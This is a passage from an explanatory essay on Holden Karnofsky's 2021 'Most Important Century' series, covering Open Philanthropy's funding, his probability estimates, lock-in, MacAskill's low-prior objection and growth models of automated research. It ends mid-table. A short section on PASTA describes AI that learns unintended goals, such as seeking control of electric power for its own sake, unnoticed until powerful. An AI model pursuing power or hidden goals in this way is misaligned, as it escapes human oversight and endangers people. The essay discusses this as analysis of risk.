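# Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" series: a grantmaker's public case for transformative AI

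## Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy and the blog

"The Most Important Century" is a series of blog posts that Holden Karnofsky, an American philanthropy executive, published in the summer of 2021. He argues that the 21st century could prove the most important in human history, because AI systems may speed up science and technology so much that a deeply unfamiliar future arrives far sooner than most people expect. At the time, Karnofsky was one of two chief executives of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that gave away the fortune of a Facebook co-founder and his wife, and he ran the side of it that funded work on the dangers of advanced AI. He was therefore one of the people with the most say over who got paid to work on the subject of his argument. If others in the field came to share his view, the strength of their agreement as evidence depends partly on whether Open Philanthropy was funding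 them.

### Whose money it was

In 2007 Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with good evidence that they help people. Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana, started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated directory of funders from the crowdfunding platform Manifund. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

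The arrangement is unusual for a fortune of this size. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz chose to help set up a separate project rather than hire their own foundation staff, and that they always meant its research to be available to other donors. Open Philanthropy's staff compared causes, looked for organisations and recommended grants, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and related funds paid for nearly all of them. Good Ventures did not always follow the staff's judgment. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) mentions openings that its staff thought outstanding but Good Ventures chose not to pursue, and gives some conservative groups working on AI policy as an example of a poor fit. Still, Forbes India reported in a late 2025 profile of Tuna that almost every grant the couple made came through Open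 Philanthropy's recommendations. The magazine put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and the foundation's assets at roughly another $10 billion, after more than $4 billion of giving.

On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving. It said it wanted to serve many donors, and it turned its programme areas into funds that outsiders could pay into (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In 2021 it had, for most purposes, served one couple, Tuna and Moskovitz. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026), and Tuna says over $200 million of that came from other donors.

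### How much of the field it paid for

*Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, by Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, Karnofsky and Berger, gives the best account of the funder's size when the series appeared. They reported over $400 million of recommended grants, including about $300 million for GiveWell's recommended charities. The rest, over $100 million, was for AI, biosecurity, farm animals, scientific research, criminal justice and the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. On AI, they named support for two policy research centres, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and major grants to Redwood Research for technical safety work and to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on trends in AI and computing.

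They gave no subtotal for AI and no estimate of what the whole field received, so a 2021 percentage can't be calculated from their figures, but one is available for 2025. Manifund lists thirteen AI safety funders with what each gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026, as of 1 November 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
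|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Six smaller funders | $17M | $98M |
| Total of the list | $566M | $1,852M |

By these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied 72 percent of the 2025 total and will supply 54 percent of the 2026 total. Both shares are rough. Manifund got the $409 million by adding two public lists of grants, $324 million from a fund devoted to AI and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks more broadly. Counting only the first lowers the 2025 share to about 67 percent. The lists also omit some grants. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving said it had committed $351 million in 2025 to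 technical AI safety, security and building up the field, which would make the share 69 percent. A fair estimate for 2025 is therefore about two thirds to three quarters.

The estimate for 2026 is looser because the $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, including biosecurity. There is also an error in the other direction, because Moskovitz is personally funding $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026, so some of the same household's money is counted in another funder's row. The table covers only grants, not what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

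A second estimate gives a rough check on the total. Open Philanthropy calculated in October 2025 that donors gave $9–15 billion to climate work in 2023, about twenty times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety, the same order of magnitude as Manifund's total for the following year. In the same article, Open Philanthropy described itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of this funding and gave that as a reason for other donors to contribute.

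Funding was probably at least as concentrated in 2021. At least six of Manifund's thirteen funders did not exist yet, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which did, gave around $5–6 million a year through 2024. But the field was small enough then that one large private gift could have changed the percentage considerably, and these sources are not enough to support an exact figure for that year.

### Karnofsky's position

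In June 2021, the month Karnofsky posted the outline of his series, Alexander Berger joined him as co-chief executive. According to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger had joined more than a decade ago to research global public health and was at first a little sceptical of the interest in subjects such as AI. The two divided the grantmaking into two portfolios, with Berger overseeing Global Health and Wellbeing and Karnofsky overseeing Longtermism.

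Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a leading moral priority. Its supporters usually argue that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so anything that shapes their overall prospects, or prevents them from existing, matters a great deal. Open Philanthropy also used the word as the name of a grant portfolio, which Karnofsky and Berger defined as work "to raise the probability of a very long-lasting and positive future". Besides grants to organisations, it had programmes for individuals, which funded students and people early in their careers who wanted to improve the long-term future, academics designing courses on longtermism, and organisers of university groups. A newcomer to the field in 2021 could therefore come across Open Philanthropy's funding well before taking a job in it.

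The two executives also aimed to roughly double their grant recommendations in 2022 and triple them by 2025. The 2025 total of over $1 billion came fairly close to the tripling target.

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, according to an editors' note above the funder's annual review. His out-of-date biography in Cold Takes' *About (+highlights)* describes him as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy research institute. By 27 August 2025, the date of Spencer Greenberg's podcast episode *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*, he was a member of technical staff at Anthropic, the AI company that his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded. According to the episode's guest biography, his work there includes designing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for which safeguards more capable models require. He left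 the funder and took up these two posts years after finishing the series, which he wrote as a funder in 2021.

### The series

Karnofsky started the blog, Cold Takes, in 2021. The name refers to his habit of letting most posts sit for at least a month before publishing them. Besides AI, he wrote about whether life has got better since prehistory, why no living composer has Beethoven's standing, and why people who hate sports might give them a chance.

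Karnofsky published a plan for the series before the posts themselves. An online bibliography dates his *"Most important century" series: roadmap* (2021) to 30 June 2021, and he added links to it as each piece appeared. The same bibliography dates *The "most important century" blog post series* (2021), the page that collects the full series, to 24 September. The roadmap, which is headed *"Most important century" series* on Cold Takes, lists eleven posts plus a guest post by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, for a total of twelve in four parts.

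The first part is about the era we live in. "All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild" starts from two observations, that humanity will probably be able to spread through the galaxy one day and that no other form of life seems to have done so. "The Duplicator" considers how the ability to copy human minds would affect the economy. "Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal" develops this idea more concretely through digital people, hypothetical conscious persons who exist as software and could be copied or run at different speeds.

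In the second part, Karnofsky turns to economic growth. "This Can't Go On" compares the last few generations of steady growth with a much longer history. In the next post, he asks what kind of AI could cause another acceleration and introduces two terms that most of the series depends on. **Transformative AI** is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. **PASTA**, which Karnofsky coined, stands for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement" and means AI that can do all the human work that advances science and technology. He claims that this capability would be enough to make AI transformative. In the guest post that follows, Cotra explains why such systems might be misaligned, meaning they might pursue aims their makers did not intend and would not want.

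The third part has four posts on forecasting. They cover how much proof to demand for a claim like this, whether the visible trend in AI's abilities helps with forecasting, a method that compares the computing power used to train AI with the computation done by brains and by evolution, and where experts stand. The last part has two posts on what to do, "How To Make The Best Of The Most Important Century?" and "Call To Vigilance". Karnofsky also wrote six supplements. In two of them he concedes weak points about how complete the automation has to be and how AI could produce **lock-in**, a state in which a civilization's values or rulers become fixed for a very long time.

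Readers who did not want to click through a dozen web pages had other ways in. There is a printable PDF, Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, a free ePub, and a Kindle edition for $0.99, the lowest price the shop would let him set, with a free file for those who preferred to install it themselves. Cold Takes' *The "most important century" series (consolidated)* is a reading of the full series as one podcast episode, about four hours long. The shortest version is the summary on the page that collects the series, Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, where Karnofsky reduces his case to five points:

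1. With enough technological progress, humanity's long-run future could be a lasting, galaxy-wide civilization that is a utopia, a dystopia or something between.
2. That future could come much faster than people think, because AI could set off an explosion in productivity.
3. AI of the relevant kind looks likely to arrive this century.
4. These claims sound too wild to take seriously, but there are many reasons to think that we already live in a wild time.
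5. People alive now could affect huge numbers of people to come, if they can work out which actions help, and at present they are not ready.

Little of this was new, and Karnofsky made "few-to-no claims to originality". He credited years of conversation, particularly with Carl Shulman, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and the influence of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He also relied on his own staff's research. Open Philanthropy ran what it called worldview investigations, in which researchers wrote up and tested the beliefs behind its largest bets, and several of the posts condense their long reports for general readers. Cotra and Tom Davidson contributed most, and Karnofsky also drew on analyses by Nick Beckstead, Joe Carlsmith and David Roodman. Berger, his co-chief executive, was among those who commented on drafts.

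This makes it hard to say whether the series was one man's opinion or the funder's. Cold Takes was a personal blog, and its about page says "All opinions are my own." (The current text must date from after April 2024, since it describes Open Philanthropy as something he used to run, so it is weak evidence of what readers saw in 2021.) But in Open Philanthropy's annual review, Karnofsky and Berger listed the series under "Other published work", which they introduced as "other work we've published this year on our research and grantmaking". They wrote that Karnofsky had drawn together much of the organisation's own research to make his case. They listed the commissioned reports, such as Davidson's on economic growth and Carlsmith's draft on the risk from power-seeking AI, under a separate heading, with the worldview investigations.

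## What "most important century" means and how improbable it is at the outset

The series title compares this century with all others, past and future, in two senses, which Karnofsky distinguished in a supplement, Cold Takes' *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*. In the first sense, this is the most important century for humanity, because humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events. Digital people, or AI systems with aims of their own, might take over that role, and people alive now would have the best chance anyone gets to influence that change. In the second sense, this is the most important century for all intelligent life in our galaxy. For that to be true, whatever succeeds humans would also have to build very stable civilizations that fill the galaxy and keep the values of this period for billions of years.

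In a footnote, Karnofsky addresses the objection that earlier centuries deserve some of the credit because they led to this one. He answers that the effects of what people did then were too chaotic to predict, while people living close to the transition have a better idea of what their actions will do. He therefore uses "important" to mean something like "offering the best chance to steer" rather than "having the largest effects".

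In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a post from August 2021, Karnofsky estimates the probability of both senses. He gives a chance of about two thirds that transformative AI arrives by 2100. If it does, he thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens too, he sees at least a 50 percent chance that the new main force will be able to create a stable, galaxy-wide civilization. Multiplying these gives one third for the human sense and one sixth for the galactic sense, which he sums up as a range of 15 to 30 percent. The low end is for the galactic sense and the high end is for the human sense, so the range is not a margin of error around a single estimate. The two-thirds figure is based on long reports by Open Philanthropy's staff, but the two 50 percent figures are Karnofsky's rough judgments.

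Karnofsky cared less about the title than these numbers suggest. On Cold Takes, he describes the phrase as mainly "a wake-up call about how high the stakes seem to be". If something even more remarkable happened five billion years from now, the title would be false, but he writes that he would still think the general idea of the series "importantly right" as long as he was right about PASTA and the unfamiliar future it could bring.

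Critics within effective altruism have found this too vague. They point out that ranking centuries requires a measure of importance, or at least a test that a century could pass or fail, which can be stated without mentioning what is special about this century. Karnofsky's definition of the human sense already contains his explanation of why this century qualifies. His headline claim is only that this "could" be the most important century, and he doesn't say how likely he thinks it is until a later post. A loose claim also wins agreement too easily, from people who would reject most of the precise claims it might stand for. And if someone refutes the title, Karnofsky can reply that he only meant to wake people up.

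The complaint about probabilities is the weaker part of this criticism, because Karnofsky did give them, and the figures in his two posts agree with each other. But he never supplied a test for comparing the 21st century with, say, the 23rd. A reader can reasonably drop that comparison and keep the claim that AI might transform the world within decades, which would be enough to justify a good deal of concern. That claim would then need to rest on the evidence about AI, and the grander title should not add to its urgency.

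### Digital people

Karnofsky uses digital people to show how the future could be both unfamiliar and permanent. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, he asks readers to imagine a computer simulation of a specific person, living in a virtual environment and reacting to virtual hunger, weather or email just as that person would. He mostly has in mind simulated human brains. He assumes that digital people are conscious, have human rights and can do most of what humans do, and works through the consequences.

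A digital engineer could make several hundred copies of herself, have each try a different approach to a hard problem, and keep only the copy that did best. Copies made for a single task could retire afterwards to a pleasant virtual life, running slowly to save money. A digital person wondering whether meditation helps could have a sped-up copy practise for several years and then compare the two, a far cleaner comparison than any trial on ordinary people. Digital people could also live anywhere computers can run, so they could settle other star systems much more easily than we could.

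However, whoever runs the server controls everything its inhabitants experience. That person could abolish cancer and hunger, or run cruel experiments on copies of people without their consent. Karnofsky thinks a world of digital people could turn out very good or very bad, and that how it starts could determine which.

The assumption that digital people would be conscious is open to dispute. Long (2022), in *Digital people*, examines a thought experiment that Karnofsky borrows from the philosopher David Chalmers, in which a brain's neurons are replaced one by one with digital equivalents and there seems to be no point at which experience would disappear. Long contrasts this with the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's argument that the brain's fine chemical and biological details are essential to how it works, so silicon parts cannot simply take over. The dispute matters a great deal to whether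 a digital civilization would contain any happiness or suffering, but much less to whether it would be stable, because one can copy and restore software whether or not it feels anything. Karnofsky also says that any technology for duplicating minds and tightly controlling their environment would have similar consequences, so his argument does not depend on digital people in particular.

### Lock-in, and why Karnofsky called it a weak point

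In *Weak point in "most important century"*, posted in November 2021 after the series had ended, Karnofsky asks what stopped the many emperors who would have liked to keep things as they were forever, and whether advanced technology would remove that obstacle.

Societies change a lot when rulers die and power passes to their heirs. New generations also bring new values. Governments cannot watch everyone, droughts and shortages disrupt their plans, and most modern ones want to improve their societies rather than keep them unchanged. Digital people need not age, and a population that had filled all its available space might have no new generations. The controller of a virtual environment could monitor everyone in it, and its inhabitants would need few resources. The wish to improve society might also fade once there was little left to improve.

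Karnofsky's case for stability over billions of years relies on digital error correction. The method is to keep several copies of anything important and, if one changes, restore it from the others. A dictator could use this to program a whole society to reset to an earlier state whenever somebody else was about to take power. A better government could use the same method to make certain human rights permanent.

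Rival societies are a harder problem, since a government with complete control at home can still lose a war. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson had pressed Karnofsky on this. Karnofsky replies that competition might end. The first country to develop PASTA might gain a technological lead equivalent to several centuries and dominate everyone else. The great powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. He does not show that any of these is likely, and describes himself as "far from confident in the thinking here".

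He then sorts long-run futures into three kinds. Governments might lock in whatever they like. Military competition might continue and fill the galaxy with the most productive and aggressive beings, in a way we could roughly predict today. Or there might be "true dynamism", where the future stays open. He argues that if this century decides between them, it could be the most important one even if the outcome is dynamism, because it would have kept the future open.

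This last step is doubtful. Karnofsky argues earlier in the same post that an open society keeps getting chances to lock itself in, while a few years under a government that wants lock-in might be enough to make it permanent. If so, still having an open society in 2100 would settle very little, and the decisive century would be whichever later one settled whether society stays open. He does suggest that people might set up safeguards to preserve dynamism, but those safeguards would have to last for billions of years, which is itself a kind of lock-in. The galactic sense therefore seems to need some sort of lock-in.

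Without lock-in, this century would still be the most important for humans, because it would be the last chance to shape the move from a world run by humans to one run by something else. Karnofsky therefore considers lock-in a less serious weak point than the question of how much, and how fast, advanced AI would change the world.

### The "wild time" argument and the growth sum

Before discussing AI in detail, Karnofsky tries to show that our period is already strange. Many people who accept that humanity may someday spread across the galaxy think it will take 1,000 or 10,000 years. Karnofsky replies that even if it took 100,000, we would be living in the sliver of time in which the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to largely populated, and we would be among the first of an enormous number of people.

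That argument supports a claim about a 100,000-year era, but it gives no reason to favour this century over the other 999 in it. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky tries to narrow the period down with a calculation about economic growth, adapted from one on Overcoming Bias.

Suppose the world economy grows by 2 percent a year, about the recent rate in the United States. It then doubles every 35 years or so. After 8,200 years it has doubled some 234 times, and its size is

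1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

times what it is today. Next he estimates the number of atoms in the galaxy. Dividing a high estimate of the Milky Way's mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind, gives about 5 × 10^69, which he rounds up to 10^70. People could not get beyond the galaxy in 8,200 years, so by then they would need to support several economies the size of today's on every atom they could reach.

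The result hardly depends on the exact inputs. If there were a million times as many atoms, 2 percent annual growth would make up the difference in about 700 years. Karnofsky also allows for more travel than is possible, since even at the speed of light people could reach only part of the galaxy in that time.

A better objection is that economic value is not made of atoms. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *This Can't Go On* found the connection between output and atoms "a bit obscure", and others told Karnofsky that creativity might keep making life better without using more material. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky responds by supposing that the best second of your life is worth as much as a year of today's world output, and that for every atom in the galaxy there is a person enjoying a year made up entirely of such seconds. Growth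 of 2 percent a year would still overtake the total in 9,150 years. (He counts ten times too many seconds in a year. Correcting this brings the date forward by a little over a century, which slightly helps his case.) He grants that this is no mathematical proof and that such growth is "possible in theory". But it would take minds and experiences quite unlike ours, and a trend only a couple of centuries old is a poor reason to expect that.

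The calculation shows that growth at today's rate is very unlikely to last another 10,000 years, but not when growth will change or in which direction. Karnofsky lists three possibilities: stagnation, explosion and collapse. A slow decline in growth over several thousand years would also fit the calculation, and the people living through it might never notice a decisive century. If we knew only that the change had to come within the next 82 centuries, the chance of its coming in any particular century would be a little over 1 percent.

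In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky paraphrases a common reaction as "Call me in a few thousand years I guess?" and answers that he tries to see things as an observer billions of years old would. Such an observer would consider 8,200 years very soon, but a funder deciding what to do in 2021 would not. To place the change in this century, Karnofsky needs something that would speed up growth, and his candidate is the automation of research.

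Karnofsky also cites a popular history of discovery by Isaac Asimov that begins in 4 million BC, in which 553 of the 654 pages cover the years after 1500. He admits that books like this may favour the recent past, but he thinks the broad impression is accurate, and it probably is. Like the growth calculation, the page count makes the last few centuries look unusual but doesn't single out the present one.

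### The low-prior objection

At most one of a great many centuries can be the most important, so any given century is unlikely to be it. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, developed this objection at length in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), before the series appeared. The title draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill asks whether we are among the most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will live.

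He starts by treating you as a random draw from everyone who will ever exist. If you live in Scotland and know nothing about how funny you are, your chance of being among its 100 funniest people is 100 in 5.4 million. Likewise, if a hundred trillion people are still to come, your chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. The chance is far lower if people settle even a small fraction of the galaxy's stars.

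Karnofsky makes a similar argument against himself, counting centuries instead of people. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on whom one counts as human. If our future is about as long as our past, the chance that a given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. But Karnofsky talks about civilizations that last for billions of years, or tens of millions of centuries, so his own figure is less than 1 in 10,000,000. He says this comes close to capturing his biggest source of past hesitation.

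One can work out how much evidence it would take to overcome such a figure. A Bayes factor is the number of times likelier the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false, and multiplying the initial odds by it gives the new odds. A probability of 20 percent, which is within Karnofsky's range, means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The initial odds are about 1 to 10,000,000. The Bayes factor needed is therefore

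0.25 ÷ 0.0000001 = 2,500,000.

For comparison, MacAskill says that a randomized trial that just reaches statistical significance gives a Bayes factor of around 3, and that a factor of 100 counts as "decisive". The case for a hinge of history rests on informal arguments about the future, which few outsiders had examined closely when he wrote. He finds it hard to see why these arguments should count for more than a good trial, let alone millions of times as much.

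Good evidence can justify believing a claim with a tiny prior probability. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet you rightly believe your eyes when you see the cards laid out. But if they come out in perfect sequence, from the two of clubs upwards, you have reason to suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is "fishy" in this way, because bad reasoning could also explain why it seems true. We notice what happens around us more easily than what will happen in a thousand years. And people who want the world to do more about extinction have a motive, perhaps an unconscious one, to overrate the importance of the present. MacAskill cites Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, who urged his ruler to seize "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

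To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that our reasoning about such questions is unreliable, and that unreliable reasoning leads to the hinge conclusion 10 percent of the time. The chance of reaching the conclusion through unreliable reasoning is then 1 percent. If the true chance of living at the hinge is 0.1 percent, the chance of reaching it through sound reasoning is only about 0.09 percent. A person who reaches the conclusion is therefore about eleven times likelier to have reasoned unreliably than soundly, even though their reasoning was 90 percent likely to be sound at the outset.

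### Karnofsky's reply on the burden of proof

Karnofsky thinks we should not treat this as an average century. If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, we are among the earliest humans, which makes it more plausible that our time is unusually important. He thinks it reasonable to expect that we will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilization within the next 1,000 centuries. One might instead assume a 10 percent chance that this happens within the next 100 centuries. Either assumption gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that matters most for the launch.

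He says this still leaves him short by a factor of about 100. Strictly, the gap is somewhat larger, because moving from 1 in 1,000 to 20 percent takes a Bayes factor of about 250. He tries to close it with the facts about growth and with a report by his staff on how soon to expect artificial general intelligence, a broad category that includes PASTA. The report uses almost no information about the field except how long and how hard people have tried, and gives a best guess of a 20 percent chance by 2100. The table shows how much the burden of proof depends on the starting probability. The figures in the fourth and fifth rows are calculated from his suggestions, but he does not calculate them himself.

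| Starting assumption | Initial probability | Bayes factor needed to reach 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One century among 10 million, all equally likely | 1 in 10,000,000 | 2,500,000 |
| One century among 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 25,000 |
| A galactic civilization starts in one of the next 1,000 centuries | 1 in 1,000 | 250 |
| The decisive century is one of about 80 with growth as fast as today's | 1 in 80 | 20 |
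| 20% for general AI by 2100, then Karnofsky's two halves | 1 in 20 | 5 |

The burden has almost disappeared by the last row, but each reduction depends on an additional assumption. The figure of 1 in 1,000 depends on a galactic civilization being close to certain within 100,000 years. If the chance of one is one in ten, the probability for each century falls to 1 in 10,000. The figure also depends on the century of the launch being the most important one, which is true only if the launch fixes what comes later. Karnofsky considers this lock-in claim one of the least developed parts of the series.

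The last row has a similar problem. How long people have worked on AI is evidence about when they might succeed, but not about whether their success would matter more than every later event in the history of the galaxy, and the two halves have to cover all of that. Suppose AI brings an upheaval as large as the industrial revolution, and nine more of that size follow before civilization settles into a stable form. If each of the ten is equally likely to be the decisive one, the two thirds chance of transformative AI this century gives about a 7 percent chance that this century is the most important in the galactic sense, well below Karnofsky's one sixth. So most of the improbability has moved from the forecast about AI to the claim that nothing afterwards will matter as much.

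Karnofsky also objects more generally to arguments from low priors. He argues that somebody presumably does live in the most important century, and that we should distrust any reasoning that would reliably lead those people to deny it. He is partly right, because no one should set a prior so low that no realistic evidence could overcome it. But a rule that misleads people in one century and gives the right answer to people in millions of others is still very reliable. Karnofsky therefore needs evidence that people in ordinary centuries would not have had. Working computers and AI programs are evidence of that kind, and they count for more than a general sense that the times are wild.

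### Whether the prior matters for what to do now

A natural response is that living at an enormously influential time is enough, even if it isn't the most influential ever. Karnofsky's remark about being "importantly right" is a version of this. MacAskill disagrees, partly because he wants to know whether to spend resources now or save them for later. He defines the influence of a time as the expected good one can do by spending a given amount of resources then. If a later time will be more influential, people who care about the distant future should invest their money and pass it on. At a real return of 5 percent a year, it would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

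He adds that influence seems to have risen as knowledge has grown. A well-educated European in 1600 who wanted to help the distant future would have done better to leave us money, since people then did not know about most threats to human survival and could have done nothing about them. We may be in the same position relative to our descendants. This is a serious challenge to a grantmaker who is increasing his spending on the long-run future.

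Yet money saved for a later generation is useful only if it reaches them, and MacAskill accepts that what matters for action is how our time compares with the times to which we can pass resources, perhaps the next 1,000 years. If one counts centuries, as Karnofsky does, ours has an initial probability of about 1 in 10 of being the most important of those ten, and a Bayes factor of a little over 2 is enough to raise that to 20 percent. MacAskill, who counts people, still thinks it unlikely that those alive today can do the most good with a unit of resources, even within that period, but the odds are no longer astronomically small. And if humans lost control of events this century, as the thesis holds in its human sense, an endowment might not stay in the hands of anyone who shared its founders' aims. The very low prior is therefore a strong objection to the title of the series but a much weaker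 one to spending money on AI now.

### Other candidates for the most important century

Some critics doubt that centuries can be ranked at all. *Why this isn't the most important century*, an entry for a blogging prize in July 2022, argues that each new century since the Enlightenment has been the most important so far, and that later ones will probably go further still. It calls the claim that ours is the most important of all "prophecy and not prediction", because nobody can foresee what knowledge people will create. The essay does not address lock-in, Karnofsky's reason for thinking that later generations might have less room to change things. But if one doubts lock-in, the essay's question of why later centuries could not matter more is fair.

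A commenter on the essay replied that the claim is a tautology, because whatever people ought to attend to is the most important thing from their standpoint. In 200 years, someone will sincerely say the same of the 23rd century. This reading makes the title trivially true, but Karnofsky clearly meant more. A more charitable reading is that we are passing through a short and dangerous bottleneck after which civilization will be much safer. Even then, it is a leap to forecast that no comparable danger will arise in the billions of years that follow.

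The economist Tyler Cowen accepts that some period may be decisive but doubts that anyone can tell which. In Marginal Revolution's *Which is the hingy-est century?* (2022), he starts from his view that war threatens civilization more than advanced AI does. If the relative peace since 1945 lasts, the most important time may have been the late 20th century, when people established that peace. Or it may have been the 17th and 18th centuries in Britain, if peace was bound to come eventually and the Industrial Revolution was the chance event. Cowen thinks it more likely that a war will eventually be so destructive that the survivors never recover good institutions. The decisive century would then be the one when that war began, or the one that made it inevitable. He sees no strong reason to expect such a war in the next 50 to 100 years, and adds that powerful AI might prolong the peace.

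Cowen's post gives a concrete case for the low-prior objection, since even someone who expects a single catastrophe to settle the future may have no idea which century it will happen in. Cowen takes the danger of war as given, so his post offers no reason to think that Karnofsky is wrong about AI. But Karnofsky has to answer the objection by arguing that AI is different because we can forecast roughly when it will arrive.

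## The argument that automated research would cause explosive growth

Karnofsky expects the change to come this century because AI might take over the work of researchers. He argues that if it did, growth would speed up far more than it has after earlier inventions, because new ideas would no longer depend on the number of people available to think of them. Most of the economics behind this claim comes from two of his colleagues at Open Philanthropy, David Roodman and Tom Davidson, whose conclusions are more cautious than his.

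### The loop that richer societies broke

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky sets AI aside and imagines a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes instant copies of people. Copies of a leading biologist could run all the experiments she has no time for. The larger effect would be on economic growth. In standard economic models, output depends on labour, capital (machines, energy and more or less everything else) and productivity, which is how much a given amount of labour and capital produces. People supply labour and also have the ideas that raise productivity, so a larger population raises output in two ways.

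He illustrates this with corn. Two people live on two units of food, and each has an idea that doubles production, which brings it to eight units. Eight units can feed eight people, who have eight ideas. These ideas are weaker and multiply production by only 1.5 each, but there are more of them:

8 × 1.5^8 ≈ 205.

The next generation therefore has 205 people and 205 ideas. Karnofsky makes the second round's ideas weaker because the easiest ones tend to come first. Whether growth keeps speeding up depends on how quickly the ideas weaken. Output rises fourfold in the first round and about 26-fold in the second. For growth to speed up again in the third, each of the 205 ideas has to add about 1.6 percent. If each adds only 1 percent, output rises less than eightfold and growth slows, even with 26 times as many inventors.

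For most of history, more food meant more surviving children. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) dates the end of this pattern in the richer countries to about 1880. From then on, people had fewer children as their incomes rose, a change known as the demographic transition. Extra output made people richer but no longer increased the population, which ended the feedback loop in which ideas raised output, output raised population, and more people produced more ideas. Growth stopped accelerating, and since about 1900 output per person in the leading economies has risen by roughly 2 percent a year.

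The Duplicator would restore the missing link by letting people turn output into more people. In a footnote, Karnofsky gives a spreadsheet example in which 100 people produce 100 units, and every ten units are enough to make one more copy of a person. After a slow start, the numbers grow too large for the software to display. When he makes the population grow at a fixed exponential rate instead, the spreadsheet runs through about 1,000 simulated years without this problem.

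### What PASTA would have to do

PASTA is the version of this machine that Karnofsky thinks people might actually build. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* allows for either a single system or a collection of systems that share the work. Karnofsky prefers to discuss PASTA rather than "artificial general intelligence" because his argument requires only something narrower.

Computers already help researchers, but they cannot do all the work of coming up with new ideas and making themselves cheaper to copy, so progress still depends on humans. PASTA systems could design better chips and more efficient software. The same money would then buy more PASTA systems, which would have more ideas. Like digital people, they could also make temporary copies of themselves. Some writers on AI expect such systems to rewrite themselves until they far surpass people. Karnofsky thinks that may or may not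 happen, but that progress would be explosive even if PASTA systems were only as good as humans at making more PASTA systems.

Karnofsky also sketches how developers might build PASTA. Machine learning trains a system by trial and error, as when a chess program plays itself and strengthens whatever led to wins. In principle, an AI could play a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement", with moves such as downloading papers or designing experiments, while human judges scored how fast science was progressing. Karnofsky calls this wildly impractical. He thinks developers are more likely to train separate systems to write papers, find errors in them and design manufacturing processes, and then train "manager" systems to allocate the work. Or they might train AI in general skills, such as learning from textbooks, and let it study science as a student does. PASTA could also arrive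 without anyone setting out to build it, once commercial products together covered every task that had required a person.

This kind of training rewards results, so the designers can only guess what goals the system has learned. Suppose a system gets a reward whenever its work brings more electric power under its control, because that often goes with advancing technology or making money. It might come to pursue electric power for its own sake, and people might not notice until the system was quite powerful. Karnofsky therefore sees the loop as a danger as well as a source of wealth, since misaligned systems would multiply as quickly as helpful ones.

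### When growth becomes explosive

A single equation shows what the loop does. Let A stand for the stock of ideas, measured by the productivity they make possible, and suppose that

dA/dt = cA^(1+e).

The left side is the speed at which A increases, c sets the initial pace, and e measures how strongly progress feeds back into further progress. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of cA^e. If e is zero, the growth rate stays at c for ever, which is ordinary exponential growth. If e is above zero, the growth rate rises along with A. Solving the equation for a starting value A₀ gives

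A(t) = (A₀^(−e) − ect)^(−1/e),

which becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = 1/(ecA₀^e). With c = 0.02, e = 0.5 and A₀ = 1, that takes 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 years. For a long time nothing dramatic happens. A reaches only 4 after 50 years, but it is 100 after 90 years and 10,000 after 99.

| Feedback, e | A after 50 years | A after 100 years | A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | never |
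| 0 | 2.7 | 7.4 | never |
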